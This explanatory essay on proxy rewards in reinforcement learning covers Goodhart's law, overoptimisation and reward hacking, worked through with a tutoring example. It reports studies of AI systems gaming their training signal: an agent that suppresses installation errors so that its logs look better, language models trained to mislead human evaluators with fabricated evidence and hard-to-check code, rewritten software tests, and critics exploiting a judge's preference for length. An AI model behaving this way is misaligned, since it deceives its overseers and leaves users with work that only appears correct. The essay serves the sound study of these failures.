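# Misspecified proxy rewards in reinforcement learning: variance reduction versus overoptimisation

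## True objectives, proxy rewards and two kinds of error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Engineers use it to control robots, to choose which advertisement a web page displays, and to adjust language models after their initial training. Often the designers cannot use the score they want during training, because it arrives too late, costs too much, varies too much from case to case, or cannot be observed at all. They then train on a substitute that they know is somewhat wrong. The substitute can produce better behaviour than the correct score would have, because it is easier to learn from, but it can also produce much worse behaviour once training optimises the substitute strongly enough to exploit its errors.

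For example, a school might want a tutoring system to teach fourteen-year-olds algebra that they still understand a year later. A test after a year would measure this fairly well, but it would give only one result per pupil, and that result would also reflect illness, a new teacher and luck. A quiz the morning after each lesson would give a score for every pupil every time. The developers might therefore train the system on quiz scores, even though they know that remembering a method overnight differs from understanding it a year later.

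### Learning from rewards

The rule by which a trained system chooses its actions or outputs is its policy. The tutor's policy takes what the system has recorded about a pupil and picks the next explanation or exercise, usually with some randomness: a worked example seven times in ten, say, and a problem to solve the other three. The reward is the number that follows each action. What the training tries to raise is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, in which a later reward counts for less:

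G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, it keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no fixed end and favours rewards that come soon. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The quantity 1 − γ can also be read as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step, so a γ of 0.95 corresponds to looking about 20 steps ahead and a γ of 0.99 to about 100.

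If each of the tutor's steps is one lesson and the yearly test comes 180 lessons later, the test keeps about 16% of its weight at a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 0.01% at 0.95. A developer who chooses 0.95 has in effect removed the test from the training, even if the reward formally includes it.

The developers can't calculate a policy's average return in advance, because nobody knows exactly how pupils will respond. They have to estimate it from sampled experience. The tutor teaches some hundreds of lessons, the software records the scores, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy. Policy-gradient methods, which are commonly used to train language models by reinforcement learning, raise the probability of actions that preceded better-than-average returns and lower the probability of the rest. Because the adjustment is based on a sample, it varies from sample to sample, and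 *Reinforcement Learning* warns that this variation can be large enough to make learning slow. Even a correct reward adds to the difficulty if it is sparse. If the yearly test is the only reward, none of the 180 lessons earns anything when it happens, and the developers have only a single number to tell the good lessons from the bad.

Regret is the true reward lost by not choosing the best available option. Suppose the tutor's best available teaching plan would give an average mark of 72 on the yearly test, but training settles on a plan that gives 67. The regret is 5 marks. Some authors instead add up the losses over the whole course of learning, but the loss at the end usually matters more to someone choosing a training reward. A noisy reward and a wrong reward can each lead to the 67-mark plan, and regret measures both failures in the same unit.

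### The objective and its stand-in

The true objective, or true reward, is what the designers, or the people affected, want the system to achieve, written as a score where possible. For the tutor, it is the pupil's understanding after a year. Even the yearly test measures this imperfectly, since it records only what a pupil can write down in an hour. In a post on the mathematics of optimising proxies, OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem, that human preferences can fail to measure what people care about, but sets it aside in its analysis. The tutor's developers can mostly do the same and treat the yearly test as the true objective, as long as they remember that it is a substitute.

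A proxy reward is the score that designers train a system on in place of the true reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) write that designers use proxies because they are easier to measure or optimise. They give the example of a recommender system, where engineers count clicks or hours watched because users' well-being is hard to measure. Language models are also trained on proxies. A person has to check carefully whether an answer is helpful or a claim is accurate, so OpenAI trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgements, and then trains the language model to score highly on those predictions.

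A proxy is misspecified if it differs from the true reward in a way that more data would not remove. Pan and colleagues sort such differences into three types, and the quiz could easily have all three. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights, as when the quiz gives nine marks for calculation and one for explanation although the school cares equally about both. In an ontological error, the proxy replaces the intended quantity with a different one, such as understanding with recall the next morning. In an error of scope, the proxy measures the right quantity over too narrow a range. For example, a quiz on this week's topic does not show that the pupil has forgotten last month's.

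*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses "misspecification" more strictly, only for a proxy that fails to preserve the order in which the true reward ranks outputs. On that usage, a quiz that gave every pupil ten extra marks would be well specified. The wider usage seems more practical for a person choosing a reward, who can often see that a proxy is inaccurate but can't yet see whether it preserves the order.

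### Noise and bias

Noise is the random scatter of an estimate made from limited samples. Suppose the developers want to know which of two lesson plans, drill or mixed review, leads to better marks after a year, and that pupils' marks on each plan have a standard deviation of 15. With 25 pupils on each plan, the measured difference between the plans will typically be off by about 4.2 marks through chance. With 100 pupils on each, the typical error is 2.1 marks, and with 2,500 it is 0.4. Quadrupling the number of pupils halves the noise, and with enough pupils the estimate approaches the true difference.

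Bias is the systematic part of the difference between proxy and true reward. Suppose drill raises next-morning quiz scores by 3 marks relative to mixed review, but lowers yearly marks by 2. With a million quiz scores, the developers could estimate the 3-mark gain very precisely, but the quiz would still overstate the effect of drill on yearly marks by 5. Collecting more scores would make them more confident that drill is better without correcting this error.

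An estimate's average squared error is its variance, which measures the scatter, plus the square of its bias, so a slightly biased score can be more accurate than an unbiased one. If the quiz overstated the benefit of drill by only half a mark, several thousand quiz scores would be a far better guide than 25 yearly tests per plan, with their typical chance error of four marks. The quiz eventually loses this advantage, because each new cohort of yearly results reduces the chance error while the quiz's half-mark bias remains. The point at which the yearly tests become the better guide has to be calculated for each case.

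The pattern of a bias matters more than its size. If a quiz overstates the value of every lesson plan by ten marks, the plans keep the same order and no decision changes. A bias of only two marks may change the decision if it applies to drill alone, because drill could then score above a better plan. A ranking error occurs when the proxy places one option above another that has a higher true reward.

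*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily ranking errors arise, using the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower with the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Similarly, a quiz on only one of three equally important topics can rank a student who knows just that topic above one who knows the other two.

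Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank any pair of policies in opposite orders. When all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. In practice, almost any misspecified proxy therefore contains some ranking errors. But the definition is deliberately strict, as Skalse and colleagues concede. It counts reversals between policies that training might never reach, and it doesn't measure how likely or how large the harm is.

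The term "reward variance", used in several papers on language models, causes a good deal of confusion because it sounds like noise but has nearly the opposite effect on learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as the variance of the reward across the outputs that a policy is likely to produce, and warn in a footnote against confusing it with the variance of gradient estimates. "Reward spread" is a safer name. Clear differences between the scores of different outputs help learning because the training algorithm can use them to determine which outputs to favour, whereas noise hinders learning by giving the same output different scores.

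Suppose one scoring rule gives four equally likely lessons 70, 70, 71 and 71, and another, on the same scale and in the same order, gives them 50, 60, 80 and 90. Neither rule contains any noise, but the variances of their scores are 0.25 and 250. Razin and colleagues prove that the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance. The thousandfold difference in variance therefore makes their lower limit on training time ten times as long for the first rule, other things equal.

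### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The most quoted version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The saying applies to people and institutions as well as machines. A school that judged its human teachers by next-day quizzes would run the same risk as the tutor's developers.

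Goodhart's law is too strong as a statement about every measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that the law had no mathematical form until a few recent attempts, which find that the damage varies. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the law holds only very weakly. But if extreme discrepancies are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, then a higher measure goes with a lower achievement of the goal among the top scorers.

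The word "target" in the law refers to optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or search selects for high proxy reward. This pressure is usually measured by the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The starting point is the reference policy, which is the policy before it is optimised against the proxy. OpenAI gives a simple example. If the developers discard every lesson that the reference policy drafts until one falls in the top eighth by predicted quiz score, the divergence is the negative natural logarithm of one eighth, about 2.1. Pan and colleagues use a broader concept, optimisation power, meaning the range of policies that a system can effectively search. A larger model, longer training, finer control over actions and better observations all widen this range, so on their account a developer can increase the pressure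 on a proxy just by using more compute.

Overoptimisation is the regime in which further increases in the proxy reward lower the true reward. Suppose pupils average 60 on both the quiz and the yearly test under the reference policy. Some training raises the quiz average to 70 and the yearly average to 66. More training gives 80 and 63, then 88 and 57. Everything after the yearly average reaches 66 is overoptimisation, but the developers, who see only the quiz, see steady improvement. Pan and colleagues observed this sequence in the Atari game Riverraid, where the true reward depended on survival and smooth flying and the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. Both rewards rose at first, and then further training lowered the true one. In other experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, the true reward collapses suddenly while the proxy keeps rising.

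Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors. In a well-known example, a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course. A tutor would be reward hacking if each evening it set exercises nearly identical to the next morning's quiz. Wang and colleagues list several synonyms or closely related terms, including reward gaming, specification gaming and reward tampering.

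Definitions of reward hacking also differ. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the term only when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy. By that test, the tutor hacks its reward only at the last stage, when the yearly mark is 57 against an original 60. A mark of 63 is below the peak but still better than no training. By the standard of Skalse and colleagues, the quiz was hackable all along, because the two measures rank the second and third stages in opposite orders. A developer deciding whether to switch the system off will probably care most about the comparison with the base policy, while one deciding when to stop training needs to know when the true reward peaked.

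None of this requires the system to be cunning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a reward model that learns to treat length as a sign of quality because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper judged the models in its experiments too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, but expected that this could change. By 2026, Wang and colleagues listed rewritten software tests and manipulated automated judges among typical patterns.

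Anyone choosing or reviewing the tutor's reward faces several decisions, and the later ones depend on the earlier. The first are whether and how soon anyone can observe the true objective, and whose objective counts if pupils, parents and the school want different things. The developers can then weigh the noise of the yearly test against the bias of the quiz and pick a reward, which could be the test itself, a version with a shorter time horizon, or a learned predictor of human judgements of the kind that language models need. Next they have to judge whether training is likely to find and exploit the errors in that reward, and limit how far training may go. They also have to check, both during training and once the tutor is in classrooms, for signs that quiz scores no longer reflect pupils' understanding. Only then can they say whether the biased reward was worth using.

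## Finding out whether the true objective can be observed

If the tutor's developers wait a year, they can observe something close to their true objective. Many designers can observe theirs in only a few cases, or never. The true reward may arrive too late to train on, cost too much to measure in each case, depend on events the evaluator doesn't see, require more skill to judge than the evaluator has, or concern situations nobody has met yet. What a developer can measure instead depends on the obstacle, so they should work out which ones apply before choosing a proxy.

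### Why the true reward may be missing

Delay is usually the mildest obstacle, because the label eventually becomes available. The yearly tests come too late to train this year's tutor, but the developers have both quiz scores and yearly test marks for last year's pupils, so they can calculate how far the quizzes would have misled them. The result applies to the new tutor only if its pupils and lessons resemble last year's.

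If true labels cost too much to collect for every answer, developers can buy them for a random sample. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, note that the reward that designers really want typically requires experts working without a time limit, often several per case, which is too expensive for training at scale. If the gap between the cheap score and the expert score has a standard deviation of 15 marks, scoring 100 answers both ways gives the average bias to within about 1.5 marks, and scoring 900 gives it to within about half a mark. The sample has to come from the policy that the developers want to judge, because the bias may be much larger on answers that training has selected for high scores than on the reference policy's answers.

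An evaluator may also miss part of what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT users, who rate answers without seeing the web pages that the model read. Developers can reconstruct some cases in full, from complete logs or by inspecting the machine afterwards, and compare ratings made with this information to ratings made without it. The hidden reward can then be observed in those cases, though measuring it takes more work.

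If an evaluator sees everything and still can't tell a sound proof from a flawed one, more information does not help. Developers can measure such an evaluator's errors on problems with known answers, such as competition mathematics, but they then have to assume that the evaluator makes similar errors on problems without known answers.

Developers cannot label outcomes in situations that nobody has encountered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross lawns and dirt paths. The robot later comes to a field of lava, for which the reward provides no sensible instruction. Developers can stage or simulate some new situations and record the limits of their tests, but they can only guess beyond those limits.

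### Evaluators who see only part of the work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between two attempts at a task. The usual model of the choices gives the probability that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B)))

where G is the return, σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better attempt. Lang and colleagues keep this formula but replace each return with the one that the person would expect from what they saw. A system trained on such comparisons maximises how good its work looks to someone with those beliefs.

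Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs graphics software while the evaluator reads a log. One package, CUDA, may fail to install, and the assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped the package or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose that skipping is worth 0, an open failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. An evaluator who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10% values that log at −0.6, so the assistant scores higher by hiding the error than by showing it, even though a hidden failure is worse. An evaluator who puts the chance at 90% values the log at −5.4, so hiding the error scores lower than showing it. In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the assistant stopped hiding errors exactly where their calculation predicted.

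An evaluator's suspicion can also make the assistant behave worse. In a companion example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant switches on detailed logs, which the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator tends to take a missing message as a sign that the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to produce the logs anyway. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the system gives up true return so that the evaluator will underestimate it less. In deceptive inflation, the system looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. They prove that, if the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't optimal must show at least one of these faults when compared with an optimal policy that looks worse. The theorem doesn't give the size of the fault.

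Designers can only partly correct for the evaluator's limited view by modelling it. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices depend only on an average of the two outcomes' values. If the evaluator thinks the outcomes equally likely, a reward of 10 for each fits those choices exactly as well as 19 for one and 1 for the other, however many comparisons the designers collect. In four small simulated cases, a learner that did not account for the evaluator's limited view failed every time. A learner given the evaluator's exact beliefs, which designers of a real system would have to guess, found the best policy in three cases, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

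### Training on approval

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on evaluators with too little time. They trained Llama 2, a small language model by current standards, to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They also trained a small coding model to write programs. They could check correctness automatically in both tasks, but they trained the models on proxy rewards. For the passages, the reward came from one of two reward models, fitted either to people's judgements of such arguments or to general user preferences. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests. Then 35 readers had up to 3 minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had up to 10 minutes to judge each program. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

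Correctness barely changed, but approval rose. The last column below covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
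| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators said the trained model's fabricated evidence was more convincing and its arguments had fewer contradictions. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

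Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and disputed that this was ordinary training. The reward models for the passage task never received the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code also cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, giving both the reward model and the model being trained the text they needed and switching to the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%.

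Chandna and colleagues changed several things at once. When they put the missing-text problems back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. Missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but perhaps not why accuracy fell slightly in the original experiment. They didn't repeat the human study or the programming task, where the code had cut short about a third of the problems. The original experiment still shows that people approved more wrong answers after this training, but it is weak evidence about how often that happens when the reward is based on enough information to tell whether an answer is right.

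Later work doesn't depend on that set-up. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, a 48% increase. It also reports more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that are literally true but misleading. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues replaced the human evaluator with a weaker language model as judge. On its own, the judge solved about two-thirds of the mathematics problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. As training continued, the judged reward kept rising, but the model's accuracy and the judge's agreement with the answer key fell.

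Kenton and colleagues reduced the damage by adding a critic that argues against each solution before the judge decides. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, up from 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak instead of declining. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%. They had to limit the critic's word count because in early trials it won almost every case by exploiting the judge's preference for long criticisms. In the judged runs, they used the answer key only to measure accuracy. In the run without a critic, developers who lacked an answer key would have seen only the reward rising and could not have known when to stop.

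### Why more data may not settle the reward

Designers could infer what people want from their behaviour instead of relying on evaluators, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a teacher sets drill every Friday. She may want lasting understanding and wrongly believe that drill builds it, or she may want a quiet classroom and correctly believe that drill produces one. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so observing it doesn't reveal which she wants.

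*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises the problem by describing a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any reward is compatible with any behaviour under some planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. The behaviour therefore rules out no reward unless the observer assumes something about how rational the person is.

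Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as statisticians usually do in such cases, makes matters worse. A person who pursues R competently and a person who pursues the exact opposite of R with perfectly inverted judgement behave identically, and the two descriptions are about equally long. A description of a creature that has no wishes and just follows its habits is shorter than any realistic account of human bias. They admit that the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a description depends on the language used to write it. People do manage to read one another's wishes, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable. Designers would have to build in these assumptions and could not verify them by observing more behaviour.

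Comparisons can reveal more. If evaluators see everything and choose according to the S-shaped formula, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every possible course of events, apart from a constant that affects no decision. How often an evaluator chooses one option over another shows how much more they value it. With β = 1, an evaluator who prefers A to B 73% of the time values A 1 point more, and one who prefers A 88% of the time values it 2 points more.

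If people always chose the better option, their choices would reveal only how they rank the outcomes, which may not be enough. Suppose one reward scores three outcomes 10, 6 and 0, and another scores them 10, 4 and 0. Both give the same ranking, but they favour different policies when the choice is between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the best and the worst, which averages 5. The first reward favours the middle outcome, and the second favours the coin toss. Inferring the full reward from choices therefore depends on a formula for human error, and if people hesitate because they are tired, the inferred reward is wrong.

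*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether such ambiguity matters. The ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that would have produced the same data lead to the same decision. Otherwise, the data are insufficient for that decision, and no later processing of them can distinguish between those rewards.

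The answer can also change when the environment does. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward can take any value on events that are impossible in the training environment without changing the expected reward of any action there. Suppose the tutor cannot see the next morning's quiz during training. A reward learned then might assign any value to teaching the exact questions, and this would matter only once a software update made the questions visible.

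### The two-worlds argument

Suppose that one pupil in ten leaves the school before the yearly test, so the developers have no yearly marks for these pupils under any lesson plan. Compared with mixed review, drill might make them 10 marks better off or 10 marks worse off. Everything about the pupils who stay is the same in both cases, and so are all the records.

Let p be the probability that the trained tutor assigns drill to a leaver. The records are identical in both worlds, so training produces the same p in both. The average loss per leaver is 10(1 − p) where drill is better and 10p where it is worse. These losses add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Choosing between the plans by coin toss gives an average loss of exactly 5 in both worlds, and no learning algorithm can guarantee less, however many records of pupils who stayed it is trained on.

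The result depends on there being no plan that does well in both worlds. If leavers scored only 1 mark lower under a third plan than under the best plan for each world, the tutor could use that third plan and never lose more than 1 mark. The gap, half of which the learner must lose, is the smallest combined loss that any available plan can achieve across the two worlds, so a compromise plan can make it small.

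*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) makes the same argument for the case where the observed reward can differ from the true one in any way. For each environment, there is then another in which the best outcomes are the worst, and every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. A robot that suspects its high reward for standing in the shower is an error could bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes might just as well be the error. Developers can avoid this problem only by making assumptions about where and how the observed reward is wrong.

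Knowing where a proxy reward is wrong may not be enough to correct it. In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) considers evaluators whose judgements are biased on a small set of hard cases, and concludes that flagging those cases would let a learner overcome the bias with a modest number of questions. The paper's definitions don't support this conclusion. They describe two possible worlds in which opposite actions are better on the hard cases. Evaluators favour the better action slightly more than half the time in one world and slightly less than half the time in the other, so they favour the same action equally often in both. The learner therefore can't tell the worlds apart by asking about the flagged cases. It would also need some true labels, or evidence of the direction in which the evaluators err.

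Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information designers would have to give a system to exclude every dangerous alternative. They measure this in bits, and a thousand yes-or-no judgements convey at most a thousand bits. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes would need an impractically large number of bits to be safe. One condition is that optimising an arbitrary objective does much more harm than acting at random. That seems plausible for a system that can rearrange the world, but much less so for a tutor, which needs only three bits to pick the best of eight lesson plans.

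### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which assumes that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. The system should treat that reward as evidence of what the designers wanted in those situations, and stay uncertain about what they want in others.

The method describes each course of action by its features, such as the number of steps taken and the area of grass or lava crossed, and a reward by the weight it gives to each feature. The designer has true weights w* in mind but writes proxy weights w̃. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it produces behaviour that is good by the true weights in the training environment:

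P(w̃ given w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ stands for the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces there, and β for how skilled the designer is. The system then applies Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to the probability of each candidate w for the true weights:

P(w given w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of w, assigned before seeing the written reward. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written, so a candidate does not become more probable merely by scoring all behaviour highly. Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

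In the lava example, the training environment contains no lava, so the robot crosses none under any proxy. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the robot's initial beliefs about that weight didn't depend on the other weights, it stays exactly as uncertain about lava as it was before, even though the written reward implicitly gives lava a definite value.

The robot also needs a cautious way of planning. Suppose it considers weights of +10 and −10 on lava equally likely, and the detour has a reward of −2. Crossing the lava has an average reward of 0, so a robot that maximises average reward crosses it. A robot that maximises worst-case reward takes the detour, because −2 is better than −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that cautious robots of this kind avoided lava in a simple grid world, including in versions where the designer had built no lava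 detector and the robot had to rely on raw sensor readings.

The method relies on the written reward working well in the situations the designer considered. The tutor's quiz doesn't meet this condition, because the developers knew that it overrated drill in the lessons they had in mind and chose it because quiz scores are plentiful. A system that treated the quiz as evidence of their intentions would infer that they liked drill. The method also requires information about which situations the designer considered, and a list of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. Even when all these conditions hold, a cautious system may do very little in a setting where almost everything is new.

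### Estimating, bounding or assuming the bias

A developer can estimate a proxy's bias only where some true labels exist. The tutor's developers have true labels for the nine in ten pupils who stay at the school. Among these pupils, drill leads by 3 marks on the quiz but trails by 2 after a year, so the quiz is biased towards drill by 5 marks. For pupils who leave, the developers have only the quiz, which also favours drill by 3 marks.

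They can still put limits on the answer by making an assumption. Suppose experienced teachers are confident that a leaver's yearly mark would differ by at most 10 between the two plans. The quiz then overstates the benefit of drill by between −7 and 13 marks for leavers, and by between 3.8 and 5.8 marks for all pupils together. Across the whole school, the true effect of drill lies between −2.8 and −0.8 marks. If the tutor has to use one plan for everybody, mixed review is better throughout that range, so the missing labels don't affect the decision. If it can choose a separate plan for pupils who are likely to leave, the better plan for them depends on the missing labels.

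The limits are reliable only if the teachers' confidence is justified, and more quiz scores can't check that. But labels that seem unobtainable are sometimes just expensive. The developers could trace 50 leavers, 25 from each plan, and pay for them to sit the yearly test at their new schools. The typical chance error would again be about 4.2 marks, which is small enough to distinguish a 10-mark gain from a 10-mark loss.

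## Deciding whose objective counts when people disagree

Test results for the missing pupils would help the developers measure the quiz's error in predicting yearly marks, but not decide whether yearly marks are the right standard. Parents may care most about exam grades, while pupils may care most about lessons they can follow without dread. When people rank two options differently, a proxy's bias is undefined until someone decides whose judgement the proxy should match.

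Suppose the tutor can explain a method in two ways. Answer A is short, and answer B is longer and includes a worked example. On a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible), 55% of pupils rate A 1.0 and B 0.8, because B takes them a little longer to read. The other 45% can't follow A, so they rate A 0 and B 1.0.

If the developers ask which answer is better and every pupil picks their favourite, A wins 55% of the comparisons. A standard preference model fits the S-shaped formula to these choices as if one person had made them all. It gives A a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. But the average usefulness is 0.55 for A and 0.89 for B, so training on this model would push the tutor towards the answer that is worse on average. Whether that is an error depends on the standard:

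| Standard | Better answer | Model's preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| What most pupils prefer | A, by 55% to 45% | Right |
| Average usefulness | B, by 0.89 to 0.55 | Wrong |
| Usefulness to the worst-served group | B, by 0.8 to 0 | Wrong |
| Only what every pupil agrees on | Neither | Unsupported |

Collecting more comparisons would make the 55% more precise but wouldn't change any row of the table. The pupils' choices also don't settle whether to use majority rule or the average. Someone who favours majority rule can argue that nobody knows whether one pupil's 0 means the same as another's, and a supporter of the average can answer that a vote gives a minute's extra reading the same weight as not understanding the lesson.

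The example assumes that pupils always pick their favourite. If they choose noisily, as the S-shaped formula describes, pupils with a weak preference choose against it more often than pupils with a strong one do. A then wins the pooled vote only if the 55% who prefer it choose it at least ten times in eleven, which requires β, the measure of consistency, to be above about 11.5. With β at 5, A gets about 40% of the votes, and the preference model scores B higher.

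### How a preference model combines opinions

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but doesn't reach the reward model. Here, the hidden context is whether the pupil can follow a short explanation. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and no restriction on the scores, a preference model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others.

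The Borda count follows the majority when there are two answers, but its result can differ from the majority's choice when there are three. Suppose the developers add answer C, which has two worked examples. The 55% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others with 55% of the vote, so its score is 55%. B gets 45% against A and 100% against C, which averages 72.5%. C scores 22.5%. The developers' choice to include C has changed the reward, and the preference model now puts B first even though no pupil has changed their mind about A and B.

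The 55% could return A to first place by claiming to prefer C to B. That would lower B's score to 45% and raise C's to 50%, both below A's. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this kind of incentive to misreport whenever developers pool their comparisons.

Pooling does less damage when opinions vary in the same way about every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the preference model then ranks answers by their average usefulness. The tutor's pupils don't meet this condition, because their opinions of A range from 0 to 1 and their opinions of B only from 0.8 to 1. In general, even unlimited comparisons aren't enough to determine which answer has the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think giving strong preferences little weight is always a fault, since a system that catered to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

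That impossibility result assumes that people always choose their favourite. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume noisy choices instead and calculate how much average usefulness a training method can lose. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average usefulness divided by the average the method achieves. For a tutor that settles on A, it is 0.89/0.55, or about 1.6. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2. With β at 10, people could get a fifth of the available usefulness.

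Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted alternative would beat in a head-to-head vote, reaches the β/2 limit. Standard training on a reward model has a worst case at least about twice as bad when β is large, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β when the policy has to stay close to the reference policy. But Nash learning would not help the 45% here if pupils chose consistently, because A wins the only possible vote.

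### What social choice theory rules out

Social choice theory is the study of rules for combining many people's preferences into one decision. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published its best-known result, which applies when there are three or more options. No rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever rankings people hold.
- It places one option above another if everybody does.
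- It decides between two options only from how people rank those two.
- It doesn't simply copy one person's ranking.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, because adding C changed the order of A and B. Majority voting on each pair breaks the first condition. If three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Adding up usefulness scores avoids Arrow's theorem, which concerns rankings, but it requires assuming that one person's score means the same as another's.

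A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, using their features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are weighted sums of features and test them against two requirements. Pareto optimality requires the reward to rank one answer above another if every rater does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to match the majority's verdict on every pair whenever some weighted sum of the features can do so. Ge and colleagues prove that the standard way of fitting a preference model can fail both.

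A model fitted to people's choices can contradict a choice they all agree on. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) traces this to disagreement on other comparisons. Where raters disagree, the fitting procedure penalises large differences in score, because a large difference in either direction contradicts some of them. This in effect limits how much the model's scores can differ overall. Fitting then favours comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences in features, and the model can get a small difference wrong even when everyone agrees on it.

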